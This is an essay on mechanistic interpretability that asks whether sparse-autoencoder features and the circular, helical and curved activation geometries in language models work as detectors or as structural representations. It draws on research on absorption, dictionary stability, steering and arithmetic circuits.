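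People often interpret a network by mapping its activations onto the variables of a simpler causal model, which leaves them a similar freedom. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that more than one such mapping can fit the same pair of models, so a critic can always look for another mapping under which the scrambled codes are in order.

A reasonable rule is to let the response to each code change but hold fixed any operation that takes several codes as input. This is close to the test Artiga proposed for hidden layers. Under this rule, the lookup recovers but the subtraction doesn't, because it has no separate entry for b that we could correct.

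To apply the rule, we need to know which operations the network performs, but in a trained network that is usually what we are trying to find out. There could also be a third consumer that has memorised a distance for each of the six pairs. Before the swap it gives the same answers as subtraction, but afterwards we could repair it by correcting the memorised distances.

Two other experiments avoid the problem by leaving the consumer unchanged. In one, we add 3 to every code, giving 3, 4, 5 and 8, which keeps the differences between them the same. Subtraction still gets all six distances right, while the lookup gives d's mayor for c and has no entry for the other three cities. In the other, we introduce a new city, e, with the code 3. Subtraction gives its distances from a, b, c and d as 3, 2, 1 and 2, while a consumer that has memorised pairs has no entry for any pair that includes e.

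A network that passed both tests and made the four predicted errors after the swap would be very hard to explain as a set of separate detectors. All three results matter, because a consumer that ignored the codes would be unaffected by any shift. In a real network, failure would be harder to interpret than success, because a large shift can push activations outside the range that later layers received in training. The same activations also usually carry other features, which the shift might disturb.

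### A warning from neuroscience

Neuroscientists talked about brain maps long before anyone talked about maps in language models. But Facchin argues in *Neural Representations Unobserved* that they haven't yet observed a structural representation in the brain, whether in single neurons, neural maps or activation spaces.

One of Facchin's cases is the part of a rat's brain that receives touch signals, where the layout of the cells roughly follows the layout of the body. Hartmann and colleagues connected infrared sensors around a rat's head to this area. The connections preserved the body layout in some rats and scrambled it in others. All the rats learned to tell infrared lights apart with a high success rate, although those with scrambled connections took longer. Facchin concludes that the layout doesn't guide what the rat does.

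But the rats had time to learn, so the rest of the brain could have adapted to the scrambled signals, just as the extra step rescued the consumer that subtracts. The experiment shows that rats can manage without the normal layout, but they may still use it when they have it. (Facchin himself notes that the experimenters changed which sensors fed each neuron as well as the layout.) Similarly, if researchers scramble a network's encoding and then retrain the network, its recovery would be little evidence of how it worked before, so they should measure the damage before any retraining.

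Facchin's criticism of similarity analysis carries over to networks more directly. Researchers compute the table of distances between activity patterns, but the brain need not contain that table, and a brain region can produce only one of the patterns at a time. Two patterns can also be similar because the brain is doing the same thing with both stimuli. A smiling face and a puppy might produce similar activity because the person is judging both to be pleasant.

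Facchin's overall conclusion depends on a strict requirement that a structural representation be a single vehicle whose parts all exist at the same time. Someone who allows the parts to be active one after another, as a rat's place cells are, needn't accept that conclusion. Language models can also meet the strict requirement more easily than his examples from the brain. Nearly all of them are transformers, which keep a separate activation vector for each word or word fragment in the prompt and use attention layers to move information between these vectors. The codes for two cities can therefore be present together, and a later layer could compare them. Researchers still have to show whether it does.

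### Decoupling in a network that only reads text

It is easy to tell when a map is decoupled from its town, but less clear what decoupling would mean for a network whose only input is text.

If the target is a city, it is always absent when the network processes text. Even a feature that only responded to the word "Paris" would be active without Paris being present, and as Williams observes, people constantly write about things that are absent, past or imaginary. Processing text is enough to produce decoupling in this sense, so decoupling can't distinguish a map from a detector. If the target is the word itself, a feature that responds to the word is as closely tied to it as a smoke alarm is to smoke.

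Requiring the network to encode something that the prompt doesn't mention isn't enough either. GPT2-Medium arrived at "Warsaw", which wasn't in the prompt, but it could have got there from "Poland" in a single fixed step, and a sprinkler also responds to smoke with water in one fixed step.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski set a more demanding standard, which requires an inner process that helps the system because it unfolds as its target would. We can look for such a process in a network by giving it a prompt that describes the road with the four cities and asks where a driver ends up after leaving a, going 200 kilometres along the road and coming back 100. The answer is b. A network that worked this out on an inner map would move a code from 0 to 2 and then to 1, and the 2 would stand for a place on the journey that the question doesn't name. If researchers changed the 2 to a 3 before the code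 moved back, the network should answer c. They would have to use a model that answers without writing out its steps, because a model takes its own earlier text as input and could be relying on that instead.

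## Are single sparse-autoencoder features detectors?

Most of the single features that researchers name and study come from sparse autoencoders, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Ramsey's complaint about detectors applies most directly to how researchers label these features, but understanding the labels requires knowing how an autoencoder works.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

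Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the network they want to understand. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the usual equations. Write x for an activation vector from the original network. The encoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers,

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

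x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

The Ws are tables of weights, the bs are constants, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of f(x) says how active one feature is. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activity and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights to make

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x))

as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error. S measures how much activity the list contains, often by adding up the entries, and λ sets how heavily this counts. Some newer designs have no penalty and simply keep the k largest entries.

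In the three-unit layer from the first section, a sentence about a bridge produced the vector (3, 4, 1). Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0.8, −0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The bridge vector is exactly 5 times the first direction plus 1 times the last, which gives no error and a penalty of 6λ. Leaving out the last direction gives an error of 1 and a penalty of 5λ. If λ is 0.5, the totals are 3 and 3.5, so using both directions is better. If λ is 2, the totals are 12 and 11, so leaving out the last direction is better. The layer's activations are the same in both cases, but the researcher's choice of λ affects which features appear in them.

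Real dictionaries are far larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Each autoencoder had 32 features for every entry in the layer's activation vector, and between 80 and 320 features were active at a time.

### From activating texts to labels

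Training produces numbered features without names. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic way of naming them. Researchers collect texts on which a feature is highly active and texts on which it isn't, show both sets to a language model, and ask what the texts in the first set have in common. For example, one feature was active on passages about Constantinople and Byzantine art, including some in French and Spanish, and got the label "Byzantine Empire". To score a label, researchers have a language model mark which new texts fit it, then compare these marks with the feature's activity on those texts.

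Labelling a feature by the texts that activate it closely follows the receptor notion. Ramsey described connectionists who found the inputs that drove a hidden unit most strongly and then said that the unit represented those inputs. The only real change is that a language model now examines the inputs. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) make a similar complaint from within the field, calling such labels correlational because a list of activating texts can't show what changes in the model's computation when someone suppresses the feature.

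The labels also bring back Fodor's puzzle about dogs and horses. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that in practice we interpret a feature by a set of examples, not by a vector. Their example is a feature that is active on both tigers and cars. On their account, the set of inputs that activate a feature is itself a concept, so this feature mixes two concepts only relative to human vocabulary. The same could be said of *fly or pellet*. Dretske could appeal to the frog's history to choose *fly* instead, since only flies ever fed a frog, but a list of activating texts contains no such history.

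### What is the vehicle?

Unlike the metal strip, which is part of the thermostat, an autoencoder's feature isn't part of the language model. The model existed before anyone trained the autoencoder and works the same way without it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes features as learned approximations of a model, whereas neurons are part of the model itself.

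The entries of f(x) can't be vehicles for the model, because none of its layers receives them. Later layers receive x, so the best candidate for a vehicle is the part of x that lies along a feature's direction, provided that something later in the model reads it. That condition is needed because we can measure x along any direction, including countless meaningless ones.

Facts about the autoencoder are easily mistaken for facts about the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that in a design that keeps only the k largest entries, a feature can be off just because others scored higher. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) trained autoencoders of several designs on activations from the same small model, Pythia-160M. The design affected how much the directions of jointly active features overlapped.

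Each feature also has two directions. Liu and Deng explain that the encoder's direction determines when the feature is active, and the decoder's direction determines what it contributes to the reconstruction. Showing that a feature is a detector requires evidence about both.

### Do features respond to what their labels name?

The texts that activate a feature labeled "watermelon" may all mention watermelons, but we can't tell from them how many other watermelon texts fail to activate it. Tian and colleagues measured this with what they call sensitivity, the probability that a feature is active on texts similar to its activating texts. For each feature, they collected 15 activating passages and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten more with the same property. They didn't give the model the feature's label, so a bad label couldn't affect the result. Then they counted how many of the new passages activated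 the feature.

In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most features did well on new passages. But of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 responded to at most half of the passages, and 23 to at most a fifth. Annotators who didn't know where the passages came from judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate their feature to be indistinguishable from texts that did activate it. They said the same of 83% of real activating texts, so the new passages were a fair test.

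Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. These averages leave out rare features and features that weren't reliably active on shortened versions of their activating texts. Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of features in the million-feature dictionaries for these reasons.

An insensitive feature can still meet Dretske's condition for indication, P(T|V) > P(T). Sensitivity is P(V|T), and Bayes' rule gives

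P(T|V) / P(T) = P(V|T) / P(V).

A feature that responds to one watermelon passage in five indicates watermelons as long as it is active on fewer than one passage in five overall, which is nearly always true of sparse features. But we wouldn't call something a smoke detector if it missed four fires out of five. Such a feature probably detects something narrower than its label, but nobody has identified what that is.

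Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, had already found one cause of these gaps, which they call absorption. They studied how Gemma-2-2B identifies the first letter of a word. One feature in a dictionary for an early layer seemed to mean "starts with S", but it did not activate on the word "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included a little of the "starts with S" direction that a probe had found.

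This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose that *starts with S* and *short* have perpendicular directions of length 1 and that the word "short" produces their sum. If the autoencoder has one feature for each direction, both have an activity of 1 on this word, and the penalty is 2λ. If its "short" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, that feature can rebuild the sum alone with an activity of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is just as good with a lower penalty, so training favours a "starts with S" feature that doesn't activate on "short".

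Chanin and colleagues then removed features one at a time to see which ones the language model relied on. Removing the "short" feature weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter far more than removing any other feature did. When they took the "starts with S" part out of the "short" feature's direction before removing the feature, the removal had no significant effect. So the model encoded and used the fact that "short" starts with S, even though the "starts with S" feature was off. The direction the probe found is therefore the best candidate here for a detector of words that start with S.

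"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model autoencoder it tested, both newly trained and downloaded. Later designs, such as Matryoshka autoencoders, are meant to handle large dictionaries better, but Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls in these too as the dictionary grows.

### Different dictionaries for the same network

If a network has one definite set of features, different autoencoders should find the same ones, but they don't always do so. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that split into three in a larger autoencoder. One responded to letters in base64, another to digits, and the third to base64 that encoded text.

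Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for the small model GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, by adding features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. For instance, the dictionary with 1,536 features had one for "make sure" that had no counterpart in the dictionary half its size. Other features made the reconstruction worse until they removed the older features that carried the same information.

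They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. The second autoencoder split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that concerned scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. This suggests that some features in large dictionaries are composites. For example, if a network encodes three colours and three shapes, a dictionary could have one feature for each colour and each shape, or one for each of the nine combinations. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-feature dictionary because it represents a blue square with one active feature instead of two. That dictionary would contain a "blue square" detector even if the network had no such detector.

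*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares the feature dictionaries of sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other dictionary, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two of 131,072 features for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Many of the unshared features had good labels. An older design, which penalises the sum of the feature activations, gave more consistent results. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a list of the features the model actually uses.

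*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) is a substantial reply. It assumes that a fixed set of basic features exists and proves that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small to hold them all will still recover the most common ones. Larger dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones. The paper tests this on two models that turn a text into a single vector, called an embedding. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every one of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the directions in which data vary most.

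They also found that broad features can come back after they split. A feature for words starting with "a" got worse as dictionaries grew, then improved again in the largest ones. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries more active features at a time, so it may have come more from the sparsity setting than from the model. Larger dictionaries can also separate mixed features. One feature in a small dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise, while the largest dictionary had separate features for them.

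The results about stability are partly compatible, because common features could be stable while many rarer ones depend on the random starting point. Peng and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary and the data but didn't focus on the starting point. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar difference between common and rare features in artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

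There is decent evidence that the directions of common features aren't artifacts of the autoencoder. But a direction can be stable across dictionaries without being useful to the network, and an embedding is the model's final output, so no later layer uses it.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Dretske requires recruitment as well as indication. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined networks in which nothing could have been recruited. They replaced the weights of trained Pythia models with random numbers, trained autoencoders on the activations and labelled the features automatically. For larger models, these labels scored about as well as labels for the trained versions. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where the same word got a new random vector each time it appeared.

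Even a network with random weights turns different words into different activations, so an autoencoder can find directions that respond to particular words. Those directions indicate words as sea level indicates the position of the moon. A good label is therefore evidence that a direction indicates something, but not that it was recruited to do so.

Other measures do distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in random models they responded to only one or a few. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that autoencoders for a trained Pythia-1B did much better than those for a random version on most tests involving concepts chosen by people, such as detecting a concept with a handful of features, though the labels for their features scored only slightly better.

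Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one version, they fixed all the decoder's directions at random values. In another, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for label quality, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on detecting concepts, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on making targeted changes to the model's behavior.

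The 0.8 rule still leaves room for a lot of learning. Suppose a genuine feature is perpendicular to the random starting direction. Adding 0.8 times the starting direction to 0.6 times the feature gives a direction that satisfies the rule and has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. That is high, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity close to zero. Such learning can't explain good scores when the directions were completely fixed, although the encoder could still learn when each feature should be active. Either way, good scores don't show that an autoencoder has found the directions the model uses.

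Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed a different risk, that among thousands of features some will match any property by chance. He tested the 512 most active features in a layer of Pythia-70M for information about whether film reviews were positive. For each feature, he generated an artificial counterpart that correlated with the other features in the same way but had no connection of its own to the reviews' ratings. He selected the 129 features that predicted the ratings better than their counterparts by a set margin, chosen so that at most about one in ten selections should be false.

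Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations goes too far. A feature for percentage signs should fail a test for sentiment, and a sentiment feature may fail if another feature carries the same information. The 129 features that passed predict the ratings, but the test doesn't show whether the model relies on those features.

### What do features do downstream?

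A detector needs an effect as well as a cause, and steering can provide evidence of an effect. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe a large comparison in which Wu and colleagues steered by increasing the activity of the feature that best predicted a concept. A language model then judged whether the answers were fluent, stayed on topic and included the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than steering with the feature, and so did further training. Kantamneni and colleagues tested autoencoder features on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player. The features did no better than the model's ordinary activations.

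These results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give autoencoders a lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues reply that autoencoders are mainly useful for finding concepts that researchers didn't know to look for, and they note that later work has had more success with steering. The comparison with prompting matters little to whether features are detectors. Prompting may be a better way to change a model's behavior, but if steering with a feature has a specific effect, that still shows the feature controls some of the behavior. Steering would count against a feature if it had no specific effect at all.

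Liu and Deng use a more systematic method that works from the model's weights and needs no texts. They multiply a feature's decoder direction by the weights that turn the model's last activations into scores for possible next words, which shows which words the feature promotes. They count a feature as semantic if its top words are similar in spelling and meaning and it influences only a few words. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models met this standard, though the share depends on their cutoffs. One such feature promoted "freezer", "refrigeration", "chilled" and similar words.

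They then removed semantic features from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B as the models processed text. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic feature that was active at the same point and had a direction of about the same length. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the semantic feature changed the score of its top word more. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 points for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the others.

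This is good evidence that many features have specific effects, but Liu and Deng's selection method partly guaranteed the result. They chose features whose directions lined up with the weights for certain words, so removing those features was always likely to change those words' scores. It would help to know how often the same selection succeeds in a random network.

The comparison with Llama shows that many features in its early layers line up with the vectors for incoming words, while features in its late layers line up with the words the model is about to produce. The activating texts alone couldn't show this difference. An early feature that responds to the word "freezer" and a late one that helps produce it could both be labelled "freezer". The late feature may be closer to what Ward calls a trigger than to a detector.

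### Has training recruited these directions?

Every feature results from two separate training processes. The language model's training strengthens connections because they help to predict text, and the autoencoder's training then selects a direction because it helps to rebuild the model's activations with few active features. Only the language model's training could recruit a direction in Dretske's sense.

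In many cases, a model probably uses the information its features carry. For example, if activity along some direction tends to occur just before the word "freezer", training will strengthen that direction's connections to the output for that word. Similarly, Gemma-2-2B carries first-letter information and relies on it to answer.

But researchers have mostly inferred this history from the finished network. A more direct test would follow one direction through copies of a model saved at different stages of training. If the direction was recruited, later layers should start to use it once it carries useful information, and should not use similar directions whose information doesn't help predict text. The test is worth doing because, as the random networks show, a direction can indicate a word before training begins.

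A common feature with a stable direction, good sensitivity and a specific effect is therefore a reasonable candidate for a recruited detector. Many other features do not qualify because they fail to activate on much of what their labels describe, appear in only one dictionary, or have no known effect.

### Could a single feature be more than a detector?

A feature's activity is a number, so the feature could be what Morgan calls an analog receptor, which is more active when more of what it responds to is present. There is little evidence for this. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that labels explained activity on randomly chosen text much less well than activity on samples that included the most activating texts. So labels tend to fit a feature's strongest responses, and it is less clear what the weaker ones track.

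How active a feature is affects what the model computes. In the absorption example, the "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main feature's was. But the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information. That might be enough for Morgan to call the feature a structural representation, but not for Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, because a later unit that multiplies this amount by a weight responds only to its present size, as the thermostat's contact does.

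A feature might be more than a detector if it is decoupled, meaning that it can guide the model when the thing it represents is absent. Peng, Movva and colleagues mention research by Lindsey and colleagues into which concepts a language model encodes after writing the first line of a poem. If a feature for a rhyming word became active at that point, before the model had written the word, and changing the feature also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, the feature would be guiding the line towards a word that wasn't there yet. But it might still be a relay, which the first line activates in one fixed step and which makes certain words more likely in another. To rule that out, we would want to see the model use the feature flexibly, reaching the same rhyme through different wording when someone changed the words in between.

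The strongest hint of something more comes from attention. At each position in a text, an attention head computes a query vector, which determines what to look for, and a key vector, which determines what the position offers to others. Liu and Deng calculate how well feature i, as a query, matches feature j, as a key:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d.

Here q_i and k_j are what the two features contribute to the query and the key, and d is the number of entries in each. The score depends on both features, so an attention head is a consumer that takes two encodings as input, and a smoke alarm has no consumer of this kind. When Liu and Deng removed features identified from the weights as specialised queries, the median effect on attention was 43 to 2,161 times that of removing a matched feature. For specialised keys, it was 9 to 37 times.

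This shows that some features help to direct attention, but a query could match a key without the match representing anything. Suppose a head scores "Paris" highly with "France" and "Rome" with "Italy". The scores might then correspond to the relation between a city and its country, and the model might succeed because of that correspondence. Liu and Deng removed one feature at a time, which can't test this. Researchers would have to change the scores for many pairs and see whether the model got worse as the scores moved further from the real relation. If it did, the whole arrangement of features would be the structural representation, and "Paris" would represent Paris by its place in that arrangement.

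## Do circles, helices and curves of features work as structural representations?

A sparse autoencoder can find one feature for Monday, another for Tuesday and so on, and each may look like a detector. But together their directions may form a shape, such as a circle with the days in order, which later layers could use as a whole. Finding the circle would not answer either of Williams's questions: whether later layers use the shape, and whether its match with the week explains the network's success.

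### The circle of days

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) looked for such shapes by grouping autoencoder features. Suppose a layer encodes the day of the week as a point on a circle. Two perpendicular directions are enough to rebuild every point, but both would nearly always be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The autoencoder does better with many directions that point at different parts of the circle, and neighbouring directions will be similar. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped directions by similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time.

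Engels and colleagues found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, each arranged in order around a circle. The larger Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. They also scored 1,000 groups in GPT-2 on how hard they were to divide into simpler features that were independent of each other or never active together. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

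A circle suits the days of the week because they repeat, and rotating around it can give the day that comes a certain number of days later. If Monday is at 0° and each later day is a seventh of a turn (about 51.4°) further on, Saturday is at 257.1°. Moving two days forward from Saturday adds 102.9°, which makes 360°, the same position as Monday.

A network works with coordinates, so it would have to rotate by multiplying and adding. A day at angle A has the coordinates (cos A, sin A), and a turn of B takes it to

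cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B,

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

Saturday is at (−0.22, −0.97), and a turn of two days has the coordinates (−0.22, 0.97). The first formula gives 1, apart from rounding, and the second gives 0, so the result is the point (1, 0), which is Monday.

Such a network would depend on the order of the days on the circle. If Tuesday and Wednesday swapped places, rotating by one day from Monday would give Wednesday. A lookup table would still give the right answers once its entries were corrected, as it did for the four cities.

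Engels and colleagues asked models 49 questions of this kind about days and 144 about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 and 10 right, roughly what guessing would give.

In the two larger models, they then took the activation at the word for the day or month, moved its position on the circle to a different day or month, and replaced the rest of the activation with an average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a question about that different day or month. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, and the results suggested that the model reads the day from the angle.

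So these models do use positions on the circle. But the experiments don't show that anything rotates, because a table with one entry for each range of angles would respond to the same changes.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for a rotation in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B and found ordinary addition instead. When asked what month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February.

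The model combines the month and the number at layer 18, in the activation at the last position of the prompt. There is a circle of months at the word "August", but probes couldn't reliably find one at the last position until layers 22 to 25.

Patching gives more direct evidence. Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activation from the sum 6 + 8 into questions about months, and the model tended to answer February. When they copied from questions about months into unrelated sums, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and the patch never made a month more likely. Activations from questions whose answer was March produced 3 or 15, depending on which sum had led to March, even though March has only one place on a circle of twelve months.

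The model's mistakes also fit this account. For offsets of up to a year, most of them occur when the count runs past December, which should be no harder than any other case if the model were rotating around a circle. When the model wrongly answered a question such as which month comes twenty months after October, patching still revealed the correct sum (here, 30) in 63% of cases.

Llama-3.1-8B therefore has a circle of months, and the earlier interventions make it likely that later layers read the month from it. But this kind of arithmetic doesn't seem to require the months to be in calendar order on the circle. If two months swapped places on the circle and we corrected only the step that turns each month into a number, the addition would work as before. For this task, the month features look like detectors that are arranged in order.

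Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and only on addition questions. They didn't test questions that require comparing two months, such as how many months separate July from September. Another model, such as Mistral 7B, might also work differently.

### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) drew a smooth curve through the same model's average activations for the possible answers. When they moved an activation along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's preferred answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Moving it in a straight line made the preference jump between days that aren't neighbours. In some of their tasks, unrelated words became more likely than any sensible answer near the middle of the straight line.

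Distances along the curve also correlated with how much the model's answers differed, at 0.99 for days and 0.89 for months, compared with 0.89 and 0.53 for straight-line distances. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) similarly reports that steering a model along the curve kept it closer to a chosen probability distribution than steering in a straight line, which missed the target.

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the geometry is more than incidental. They explain well why ordinary steering can fail: it follows a straight line through regions of activation space where the network's activations rarely fall. But they worked at layer 28, long after the model had done the addition. A consumer with a separate response for each stretch of the curve would also produce Tuesday before Wednesday. And their measurements compare the curve with the model's own answers, so the results can't show whether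 success depends on the curve matching the week.

### Adding on a helix

Numbers have a more elaborate shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the activation at a number a is well approximated by a combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

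They call this a helix, because that is the path of a point that circles while moving steadily forward. We can picture it as a straight scale with four dials, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add 27 and 35 on the dial with period 10, we add 252° and 180° to get 432°, which is equivalent to 72°, the position for numbers ending in 2. On the dial with period 100, we add 97.2° and 126° to get 223.2°, the position for 62. The period-100 dial would be enough if the network could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, and the faster dials help to separate them.

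Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the real activation at a number with the point their helix formula predicted. This restored the correct answer in GPT-J almost as well as the real activation did, and much better than a polynomial with the same number of terms. The formula also worked for numbers left out of the fit. Removing the helix's dimensions damaged addition about as much as removing the entire activation. As a control, they fitted a helix to the numbers in random order, and it had no causal effect. This shows that the model's codes follow the order of the numbers. The control differs from the earlier scrambling test because they shuffled the numbers in their formula, not the model's codes.

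They propose that attention heads bring the codes for both numbers to the last position, and that feedforward layers then rotate one by the other to produce the code for the sum. A code for the sum appears at that position, and replacing the activation with a fitted helix for the sum preserves much of the model's ability to answer. But they couldn't isolate the multiplications that the trigonometric formulas require. The code for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other models. In GPT-J, the helix explained multiplication and division less well than addition.

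Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, each implemented by particular neurons. A study of Llama-3.1-8B by Feucht and colleagues suggests that this account and those based on circles or helices may partly be different descriptions of the same mechanism. They found 28 feedforward neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's total, that matter for ordinary sums as well as for sums with months, days and hours. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other feedforward neurons cut it only to 86%.

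One of these neurons multiplies two signals. The first is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is strong when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. This looks like a heuristic about remainders. Each neuron also contributes an arrow on one of the dials, and the arrows on each dial add up to one that points at the correct sum. So a set of simple rules can carry out something like a rotation.

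Damaging one dial also causes the expected kind of error. Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues removed just these two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring numbers, such as 13 or 15 when the sum was 14. This is better evidence about success than the circle of days provides, because removing one part of the structure makes the model worse at the distinction that part encodes. The errors GPT-J makes without intervention are less informative. Over 70% of its wrong numerical answers are off by exactly ten, and numbers ten apart share a place on the three fastest dials, but a rule about last digits would produce the same errors.

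A model could also contain both a rotation and some stored answers. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models often use several mechanisms in parallel, and see this as one way the models' understanding differs from ours. Parallel mechanisms could explain why some interventions have only partial effects. Feucht and colleagues had to multiply the strength of the dials by ten to steer the model to a different sum, and they suspect that the dials alone can't fully override what later layers compute.

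Small networks trained only on modular addition (addition on a clock face) give some evidence against a pure lookup table. Liu and colleagues found that these networks learn to answer new sums when they develop circular codes for the numbers. Memorising the sums they were trained on wouldn't produce that ability.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed width. The model receives words and word fragments without their character counts. It has to learn their lengths, add them up, and compare the total with the length of earlier lines. In one example, the lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The likely next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break.

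Ten features track the character count. One is active from roughly 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from 45 to 65, much as place cells respond to overlapping stretches of a path. Usually two or three are active together, and their relative strengths identify counts in between. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The ten features lie along the curve.

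When Gurnee and colleagues removed these six dimensions in an early layer, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next item was a line break. They also replaced the code for a count of 42 characters with codes for other counts, and this changed whether the model broke the line. So the model uses positions on the curve.

To detect the end of the line, the model needs to compare the count with the line's width, which it encodes on a second curve. For example, if each character added 2° on a dial, a count of 42 would be at 84° and a width of 50 at 100°. An attention head that turned every count forward by 16° would line these two up, so their dot product would be 1. A count of 20 would still be 44° from the width after the turn, and the dot product would be 0.72. The same turn would line up a count of 72 with a width of 80, so a single head can recognise an approaching boundary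 for any width.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights do this with the real curves. Several heads use different offsets, because a single head would respond similarly whether 5 or 17 characters remained. These heads respond to a relation between two codes, as Shea's definition requires.

Nobody has scrambled the order of the counts along the curve inside the model, but there is a mathematical reason to expect that doing so would ruin the comparison. An attention head applies the same linear transformation to every count. Gurnee and colleagues point out that for most strongly curved arrangements, no linear transformation slides the whole curve along itself. This curve has such a transformation because it is close to a combination of regular waves, like the dials. If the counts lay along the curve in random order, a linear transformation of a six-dimensional space would have only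 36 adjustable numbers to match 150 counts to their widths. So the comparison works because order and spacing on the curve match order and spacing on the line.

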